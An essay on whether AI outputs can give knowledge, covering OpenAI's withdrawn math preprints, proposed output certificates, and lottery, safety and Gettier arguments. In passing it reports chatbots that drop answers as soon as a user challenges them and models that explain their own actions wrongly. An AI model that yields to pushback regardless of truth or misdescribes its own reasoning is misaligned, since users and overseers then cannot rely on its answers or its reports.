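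OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing 722. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction on which the other two depended, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). *New Math from OpenAI*, by the blogger thezvi, says all three came from a group of manuscripts without Lean proofs. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays OpenAI's statement that an internal audit uncovered the errors, but Infobae credits outside experts with finding the one that led to the withdrawals.

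Three withdrawals out of 722 is about 0.4%, but the count includes only mistakes somebody noticed, as with the hospital's 12 reported mistakes, so it doesn't give an error rate. Liu reports that OSVerify, running on GPT-6 Astra, found mistakes that OpenAI's own model had overlooked in each of 11 OpenAI preprints. Such mistakes can range from a misprint to a fatal gap. The 11 preprints may not be typical, because Liu lists this among selected results.

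Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae reports that he is mainly worried about the manuscripts without Lean proofs. He also thinks OpenAI should publish the problems its model failed to solve.

The number of failures affects how much confidence a published result deserves. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. Suppose, for illustration, that it solved 350 of them and wrote a false proof for each of the others, and that OpenAI's checks passed 95% of the true proofs and 1% of the false ones. About 332 true results and 37 false ones would be published, so about one in ten published results would be false even with checks this accurate. If the checks passed 5% of the false proofs, more than a third of the published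 results would be false.

Another model's judgment of a manuscript may be weak evidence of whether the manuscript is correct. In Superinteressante's *Matematicalipse*, the mathematician Melissa Lee describes asking GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the most prominent results and getting the reply that it was a serious hallucination that nobody should cite without a full expert audit. This verdict is evidence against the result only if the model is less likely to produce it for a correct proof than for an incorrect one that is equally surprising and hard to read.

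### No certificate, no verdict

Jülich (2026), in *Upholding Epistemic Agency*, proposes a rule for AI systems in high-stakes areas, where outputs can affect matters such as health, liberty, legal status or public debate. A system could assert or deny a claim only if it supplied a certificate that the public could inspect and challenge. The certificate might combine cited records with a computation that others can audit. Without a certificate, the system would have to return "Undetermined" and give a type of reason.

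The idea comes from the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, who held that a mathematical statement can be asserted only when someone has a construction that proves it. In Jülich's version, "Asserted" means that the public record at the time supports the claim well enough to meet a declared standard. The claim may still be false, and the verdict can change as the record changes.

Jülich also argues that a system under this rule needs a third option, "Undetermined", besides "yes" and "no". A system that always answered "yes" or "no" with a sound certificate would settle every question in its declared scope, which is impossible if the available evidence leaves some of those questions open. Jülich concludes that developers may not make the system return "Undetermined" less often just because they want more answers.

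Lean comes close to this ideal, since a mathematician can publish a proof of a statement, a proof of its negation, or neither. In other subjects, the value of a certificate depends on how often false claims receive one. An assistant that attached a real but irrelevant source to every answer would seem to follow the rule, but readers could not use its certificates to tell true answers from false ones.

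A certificate is also of little use if outsiders can't see it. Because OpenAI published its 722 manuscripts, mathematicians could begin looking for errors immediately. But when it announced in October that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematical basis of particle physics, it gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists, who kept it private for about a month. According to *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a blog post highly critical of OpenAI, the committee assessed the main material mostly by checking that the Lean code agreed with the claims in the text. Other readers could not contest that assessment until the proof was released.

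Jülich's rule also has a drawback, because uncertified answers can be good evidence. It would require the plain assistant to return "Undetermined" to all 1,000 questions, and its user would lose the evidence its answers provide. The rule restricts only categorical verdicts, so it might allow an answer such as "probably, but nobody has checked". Jülich is wary of such answers because he thinks systems that merely adjust their confidence still encourage people to treat contested claims as settled. However, Steyvers and colleagues found that people gave less credence to answers that began "I am not sure".

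### Whether stability is evidence of truth

Vardi and Sedoc designed their reliance certificate for recommendations that nobody can prove or look up. It records whether a model keeps its choice when the question is repeated or changed, and a second language model writes the changed versions. There are two grades between "No Warrant" and "Strong Warrant". A recommendation gets "Conditional Warrant" if the model switches when the question gives more detail, and "Basic Warrant" if it switches only in a broader or related situation.

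Vardi and Sedoc compared the grades with agreement among human judges and also tested them on 40 questions that experts had sorted in advance by how much warrant a recommendation should have. For all six models, the average grade never fell as the experts' category rose, and for five of them the upward trend was statistically significant. The certificate therefore partly matches experts' expectations, but the experts' categories were not known correct answers.

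Stability is evidence of truth only if true recommendations are more stable than false ones. Suppose a model's recommendations are right 80% of the time, and 90% of the right ones survive the tests. If 45% of the wrong ones also survive, passing should raise a user's credence from 0.8 to about 0.89, and failing should lower it to about 0.42. If 90% of the wrong ones survive, neither result should change her credence. Tan and colleagues found that some wrong answers are just as stable as right ones.

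In this example a failure changes her credence much more than a pass does. Some failures are also direct evidence of error. If a model's choice changes when only the order of the options changes, at least one of its choices was wrong, unless the options are equally good.

Vardi and Sedoc draw on philosophers such as Ernest Sosa and Timothy Williamson, who require a belief to be safe, meaning that it could not easily have been false. The certificate tests only whether a recommendation stays the same in similar circumstances, not whether it is true. Someone who looked at Russell's stopped clock from five angles would get the same reading every time, whether or not it was right.

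A test closer to Nozick's would change the facts so that the other option became better, and check whether the model switched. Suppose a model recommends drug A over drug B, and is then told that the patient is allergic to A. A good adviser would switch to B. Under the certificate, that switch would limit the recommendation to "Conditional Warrant", which is reasonable, because the advice holds only for patients without the allergy. But a model that ignored the allergy could get a higher grade for the same recommendation. The tests might also miss the problem if the model that writes the variations never includes an allergy.

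Researchers could measure how reliable the grades are by applying the same tests to questions with known answers and counting how many recommendations in each grade were right. They would then have to assume that the results carried over to questions without an answer key, which the certificate is meant for. Collins found the same difficulty with artificial pulses.

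## Whether a probably true output can give knowledge

A user who knows that her assistant is right 80% of the time, and knows nothing else relevant, should give its next answer a credence of 0.8. Suppose she does, and the answer is true. The answer has improved her warrant, but she may still lack the warrant that knowledge requires, and it may be wrong for her to believe it outright. Many philosophers think that greater accuracy would not by itself change this, and their main evidence comes from lotteries.

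### The lottery problem

In *Four Arguments for Denying that Lottery Beliefs are Justified*, Martin Smith describes a fair lottery with 10,000 tickets and one winner. After the draw, a ticket holder who hasn't heard the result believes, based only on the odds, that her ticket has lost. She has a 0.9999 probability of being right, which is higher than the accuracy of almost any assistant. Yet most philosophers deny that she knows her ticket has lost, and Smith cites studies suggesting that non-philosophers agree.

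If a ticket holder reads in a reliable newspaper that ticket 6255 won, she does know that her own ticket, 5472, lost. Pritchard (2012), in *Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology*, argues that the newspaper gives her knowledge even though it is weaker evidence than the odds, since a misprint is more likely than a win. The claim that it is weaker evidence isn't quite right about her own ticket. She is wrong about 5472 only if it won and the newspaper also misprinted the result. If the newspaper prints the wrong number once in 1,000 draws, the chance of that is about one in ten million.

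The puzzle remains in another form. People count her belief that 6255 won as knowledge, though its probability is only 0.999, but not her earlier belief that 5472 lost, which had a probability of 0.9999. Something other than probability must explain the difference.

### Sensitivity

A belief passes Nozick's sensitivity test if the person would not have held it had it been false. The belief of the man with the stopped clock failed this test. A woman's belief that her lottery ticket lost also fails if she bases it on the odds, because she would have reasoned the same way if the ticket had won. Her belief passes if she bases it on the result in the newspaper, because the newspaper would have printed her number if she had won.

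An assistant can give two correct answers in the same tone even though only one supports a sensitive belief, meaning one the user would not hold if it were false. Suppose it correctly answers that Canberra is the capital of Australia. If Australians had chosen Melbourne instead, Melbourne would have appeared as the capital in the training text, and the assistant would probably have answered "Melbourne". Now suppose it guesses an obscure person's birthday and happens to be right. It would have given the same date if she had been born a day later, so the user's belief about her birthday is not sensitive.

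However, requiring sensitivity seems to rule out too much. In one of Pritchard's cases, Ernie drops a bag of rubbish down the chute in his block of flats and believes a few minutes later that it is in the basement. Most people would say he knows this, even though he would have believed the same thing if the bag had caught on something halfway down. An assistant may correctly tell a user that a museum closes on Mondays, having learned this from years of text. If the museum had changed its hours this morning, the assistant would have given the same answer, but that seems a poor reason to deny that the user knows.

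### Safety

Pritchard therefore prefers a safety requirement, which depends on how easily a belief formed in the same way could have been false. Ernie's belief is safe if nothing in the chute was likely to catch the bag. The lottery belief is unsafe because a slightly different draw could have made ticket 5472 win.

A true mathematical answer could not have been false, so the safety of believing it depends on whether the same method could easily have given a different, false answer. Pritchard imagines Mathema, who works out 12 × 13 on a broken calculator that displays random numbers, and by chance gets 156. Her belief is unsafe because she could easily have got another number and believed that instead. Belief in an assistant's answer is unsafe for the same reason if the assistant would give the right answer in only six fresh conversations out of ten. If it would give the right answer every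 time, the belief passes this part of the test.

Pritchard's later paper, *Generative AI is untrustworthy* (2026), applies safety to systems such as chatbots. He accepts that they are generally reliable but argues that trusting one, with no other support, never gives knowledge. They usually retract an invented answer as soon as a user challenges it, and they can misdescribe a picture after pixel changes that no human would notice. He concludes that they are indifferent to truth and can therefore easily produce falsehoods.

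To show that reliability does not guarantee safety, Pritchard describes a parachute that opens 99% of the time but has a flaw that, on every jump, nearly stops it from opening. The example does not clearly separate safety from reliability, because near-failures are evidence that the parachute will soon fail more than 1% of the time, which is reason enough to reject it. Pritchard also says that a reserve parachute restores safety, but an independent and equally reliable reserve would also cut the chance that no parachute opens from 1% to 0.01%.

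Pritchard's evidence shows that some answers are fragile, but not that all of them are. A case from his 2012 paper supports his conclusion better. Barney looks at a real barn in an area where most of what look like barns are façades. His belief that it is a barn is true, but Pritchard denies that Barney knows this, because he could easily have been looking at a façade. A user who receives 800 true answers among 200 false ones that look the same is in a similar position, although a smaller share of what she sees is fake.

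Her belief about Canberra is then unsafe if the close alternatives include other questions she might easily have asked, but safe if they include only other ways that asking this question might have gone. Deciding which alternatives count as close is the generality problem again, and the safety condition does not solve it.

### Normic support

Smith's *What Else Justification Could Be* explains the lottery differently, using the example of a computer that chooses its background colour at random. The background is red one time in a million and otherwise blue. The owner knows this but hasn't looked at the screen, so he should give blue a credence of 0.999999. Bruce, who knows nothing about the mechanism, looks and sees blue. Bruce is more likely to be wrong than the owner, because he might be hallucinating or the lighting might be odd. But if Bruce is wrong, something must explain his mistake,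 whereas the owner would be wrong simply because the computer picked red.

Smith says that evidence normally supports a proposition if the proposition is true in all the most normal situations in which the evidence is true. A situation is more normal in this sense if it needs less explanation, however often it occurs. Bruce's visual evidence normally supports his belief, but the owner's statistics do not. *Justification, knowledge, and normality* (2020) presents this view as a way to separate beliefs based on testimony from lottery beliefs without making justification too external to the thinker.

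For an assistant, the question is whether a false answer would call for an explanation. The American Philosophical Association's *Learning from AI's Bullshit* (2025) objects to the word "hallucination" because it suggests something has gone wrong when the system may be working as designed. That objection fits a wrongly guessed birthday, an error that Kalai and colleagues' theorem leads one to expect. But if a good assistant named Melbourne as Australia's capital, one would look for a cause, such as a corrupted source.

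But normic support depends on the user's evidence. If all she knows is that the assistant gave this answer and that it normally gets a fifth of its answers wrong, then, given her evidence, an error about Canberra would need no more explanation than any other error. On Smith's view, she should then have a credence of 0.8 and suspend belief. She could properly believe the answer if she also knew that the assistant does not normally make mistakes about capitals.

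Smith also argues that the lottery belief has no resilience. If its holder overhears a stranger say that ticket 5472 won, she should believe the stranger at once, and Smith infers that the odds had given her no justification to overcome. Another explanation is that the odds were good evidence but the stranger's remark was stronger evidence. If the stranger is right 99% of the time and his errors fall evenly on the other tickets, her credence that 5472 won should rise from 0.0001 to 0.99, because a mistaken stranger would hardly ever name that particular ticket.

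An assistant's answer does better than the odds on Smith's own test. Suppose a user starts at 0.5 on a yes-no question, the assistant answers "yes", and an equally accurate, independent source then answers "no". Her credence in "yes" should fall from 0.8 to 0.5. Without the assistant's answer it would have fallen to 0.2, so the assistant's answer counterbalanced the other source's.

The normic view has a problem too. Smith's *Justification, Normalcy and Randomness* presents a puzzle about someone who is about to flip 100 fair coins. The chance that they all land heads is less than 1 in 10³⁰, but that sequence needs no more explanation than any other. The view therefore seems to imply that she isn't justified in believing it won't happen.

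### A thermometer with a hidden helper

A belief can be safe and still seem to fall short of knowledge. Pritchard's example is Temp, who learns the temperature of a room from a broken thermometer. Its reading fluctuates at random, but a hidden helper adjusts the heating so that the room always matches the reading. Temp is never wrong, so his beliefs are reliable and safe. Pritchard denies that they are knowledge, because the reading should respond to the room's temperature and does not. He concludes that knowledge requires safety and also that the person's success be a product of her cognitive ability.

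An office assistant could put its user in Temp's position. Suppose it invents the times of meetings, and a manager secretly reads each answer and moves the meeting to match. The user is always on time, and after a long enough record her credence in its answers should be near 1. That credence guides her well until the manager goes on holiday, and nothing in the record would warn her of the change.

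*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) finds a related problem in models that act correctly but explain their actions wrongly. Following Ernest Sosa, it distinguishes performances that are merely accurate from apt ones, which succeed through competence, and it treats these models' successes as a kind of luck. But a wrong explanation is weak evidence of luck. Philosophers often discuss people who can reliably tell the sex of chicks without being able to say how. If these people tried to explain their method, they might well be wrong, but their sorting still wouldn't be a matter of chance.

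### Buses, witnesses and gatecrashers

Lawyers and philosophers have long argued about whether bare statistics can settle a case. In a standard example, a bus causes a crash, and the only evidence of who owned it is that the Blue Bus company runs 80% of the city's buses. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, holds that this is not enough to punish the company, or even to stop looking for witnesses, because the figure has no direct connection to this particular crash.

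He thinks that some outputs of machine learning resemble such evidence. If 2% of patients have a disease, a program that reports "no disease" for everyone is right 98% of the time. A patient who knows the base rate should already have a credence of 0.98 that she does not have the disease, and the report should not change it. The output therefore adds no warrant, even though the program is very accurate.

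An assistant that is right 80% of the time whichever river is longer is more like an eyewitness. Suppose a witness who identifies the colour of buses correctly 80% of the time reports that the bus was blue, in a city where half the buses are blue. The probability that it was blue is again 0.8, but the witness would probably have given a different answer if the bus had been red, whereas the company's market share would have been the same. An assistant's answer can also be merely statistical evidence. If a user asks whether a certain surgeon was a man, and the assistant answers "yes" only because most surgeons are, she has learned only a statistic about surgeons in general.

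In a related puzzle, 1,000 people attend a rodeo but only 300 paid. The chance that any given attendee is a gatecrasher is 0.7, and civil courts usually require only that a claim be more likely than not. On the statistics alone, the organisers could therefore win a case against every attendee, including the 300 who paid.

These verdicts may partly reflect the purposes of courts. A bus company that is liable for crashes according to its market share has less reason to drive carefully, a concern unrelated to what anyone knows. *Statistical Evidence* (2022) doubts that epistemic objections unrelated to accuracy neatly establish that statistics are insufficient for legal responsibility. So the law's reluctance to rely on statistics gives only limited support to the view that a private user may not believe a probable answer.

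### Whether true chatbot answers are Gettier cases

*Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (Gettier, 1963) challenged the idea that knowledge is justified true belief by describing justified beliefs that are true only by luck. The philosophers Hunter Kallay and Kristina Gehrman claim in VentureBeat that chatbots produce beliefs of this kind whenever they get something right. They compare users to travellers in a story by the eighth-century Buddhist philosopher Dharmottara. The travellers mistake a mirage for water, then find real water under a rock at the same spot. Kallay and Gehrman grant that evidence for a chatbot's answer probably exists somewhere in its training text, but say it played no part in producing the answer.

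The comparison with the mirage fails for well-attested facts. The water under the rock did not cause the mirage, but Canberra appears repeatedly in the training text as the capital because it is the capital, and the model's answer depends on that text. Hila points out that a language model has no access to the reasons behind the information it passes on, but the reader of an atlas does not receive the evidence behind its entries either, and few would call her true beliefs about capitals lucky.

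The comparison fits guesses much better. The number of correct guesses depends on how many possible answers each question has. Suppose the assistant gets 800 of 1,000 questions right, some because it has learned the answer and others by guessing at random.

| Possible answers per question | Learned | Lucky guesses | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 600 | 200 | 200 |
| 4 | 733 | 67 | 200 |
| 100 | 798 | 2 | 200 |

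On yes-no questions, a quarter of the true answers are lucky guesses, but with 100 possible answers, almost none are. A real model's answers don't divide so neatly into learned ones and guesses, since some may rest on a partial pattern. Still, the claim that every true answer is a Gettier case is clearly too strong.

Calling the user's true belief a Gettier case also conflicts with Kallay and Gehrman's view that a model's attempt to justify its answer is not a justification. A Gettier case in the usual sense requires a justified belief, and on their view the user doesn't have one if her only support is the model's attempt. Krzanowski and Lipińska argue that language models have no beliefs or justification, so the belief in a Gettier case must be the user's, not the model's.

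*Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) makes an even stronger claim about AI agents, systems that use models and other tools to carry out tasks. It argues that even an ideal model generates propositions and observes nothing, so better generation is epistemically irrelevant unless the system gains new observations. It proposes that the system keep observations, computations and generated text apart, so that a generated claim can't pass for an observation just because a tool returned it. This precaution is sensible, but the general claim is wrong. A detective who reasons better from the same clues will name the right culprit more often, and her conclusions deserve more credence.

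### Whether the user must know which answers are lucky

On the yes-no questions, the user receives 600 learned answers, 200 lucky ones and 200 false ones, all in the same tone. An externalist can say that she knows the 600 learned answers if she believes them, even though she can't tell which they are. On Smith's view, her evidence is the same for all 1,000 answers, so she is justified in believing either all of them or none, and her knowledge of the error rate suggests that she is justified in believing none.

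Knowledge is usually thought to require belief. If outright belief takes a credence of 0.9, a user who properly stops at 0.8 believes none of the answers and so knows none of them. Another user, who has never seen the tally and gives every answer a credence of 0.97, believes all 1,000. If the externalist is right, then, oddly, the overconfident user knows 600 things that the careful one doesn't. The externalist can reply that the careful user has still chosen the better policy, since the other also acquires 200 false beliefs. That seems right, and it suggests that knowing more is not always a sign of using an instrument well.

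To have knowledge without such overconfidence, the careful user needs a way to sort true answers from false ones. Magnus (2025) surveys the strategies people use to decide whether to believe more familiar sources and argues in *On trusting chatbots* that chatbots present a new challenge. Labels, repeated questions and sources she can read give her some help. Pritchard also allows that someone can gain knowledge with a chatbot's help if she combines its answer with independent support, because her belief then no longer rests on trust in the chatbot alone.

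### High probability and long chains of answers

In *Justification as 'Would-Be' Knowledge*, McGlynn defends the more traditional view that a belief is justified when the evidence makes it likely enough. On this view, one can be justified in believing that a lottery ticket has lost without knowing that it has.

The view is harder to accept when a reader combines many answers. Suppose a report contains 100 independent answers, each with a probability of 0.99, and the threshold for belief is 0.95. A reader may believe each answer, but the probability that all 100 are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. She may believe any five of them together (0.951) but not six (0.941). Among any 69 of them, at least one is probably false.

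The lottery case leads to a paradox. If the odds justify the belief that ticket 5472 has lost, they justify the same belief about each of the 10,000 tickets. Together these beliefs imply that every ticket lost, but one ticket won. The reasoning relies on closure, the principle that one is justified in believing whatever one competently deduces from justified beliefs. Smith reports that Henry Kyburg and Richard Foley accept the lottery beliefs as justified and reject closure, while others, including Keith Lehrer, do the reverse. A few philosophers hold that a person can justifiably believe that some tickets have lost, but not too many at once. Smith objects that whether a new belief is justified would then depend on which beliefs the person happened to form first.

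Normic support avoids the paradox but has an unwelcome consequence. If each of the 100 answers is true in all the most normal situations, then so is the whole list. A reader whose evidence normically supports each answer may therefore believe that the report contains no errors, although the probability of that is only 0.37. For an assistant's output, rejecting closure seems better than accepting this result, since an experienced editor can believe every sentence in a long report and still expect to find a mistake somewhere.

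The figure of 0.37 depends on the answers being independent. If all 100 came from one database with a 99% chance of being entirely right and a 1% chance of being entirely wrong, the probability that they are all true would be 0.99. The expected number of errors would still be one.

### Decisions that need knowledge

Vandenburgh argues that a machine-learning system deserves trust only if its users can know that its outputs are correct, partly because many philosophers think one must know something before acting on it or ending an inquiry into it. Pritchard appeals to a similar idea with an example in which someone tears up your lottery ticket because it will almost certainly lose. He says you would be appalled and would complain that they didn't know it had lost.

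Credence can explain that complaint as well. If the prize is £5,000, a ticket with one chance in 10,000 is worth about 50p, and the holder gains nothing by tearing it up. After the newspaper has named another ticket, the holder's ticket is worth a twentieth of a penny. People also often act sensibly on things they don't know, as when they insure a house or take an umbrella. A well-founded credence is enough when someone can weigh the possible outcomes by their probabilities, as a lawyer can when deciding which of ten doubtful citations to look up first.

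A lawyer needs more than a probably true output when she tells a court that a case exists, because her listeners will rely on the statement without the probability attached. The same person may have to meet both the standard for acting and the stricter standard for asserting. A doctor who has a credence of 0.8 that a patient has pneumonia, based on a program's reading of an X-ray, may be right to start antibiotics immediately, since waiting could be worse. But if he writes "pneumonia confirmed" in the notes, the next doctor may see no reason to order the test that would have shown it was something else.
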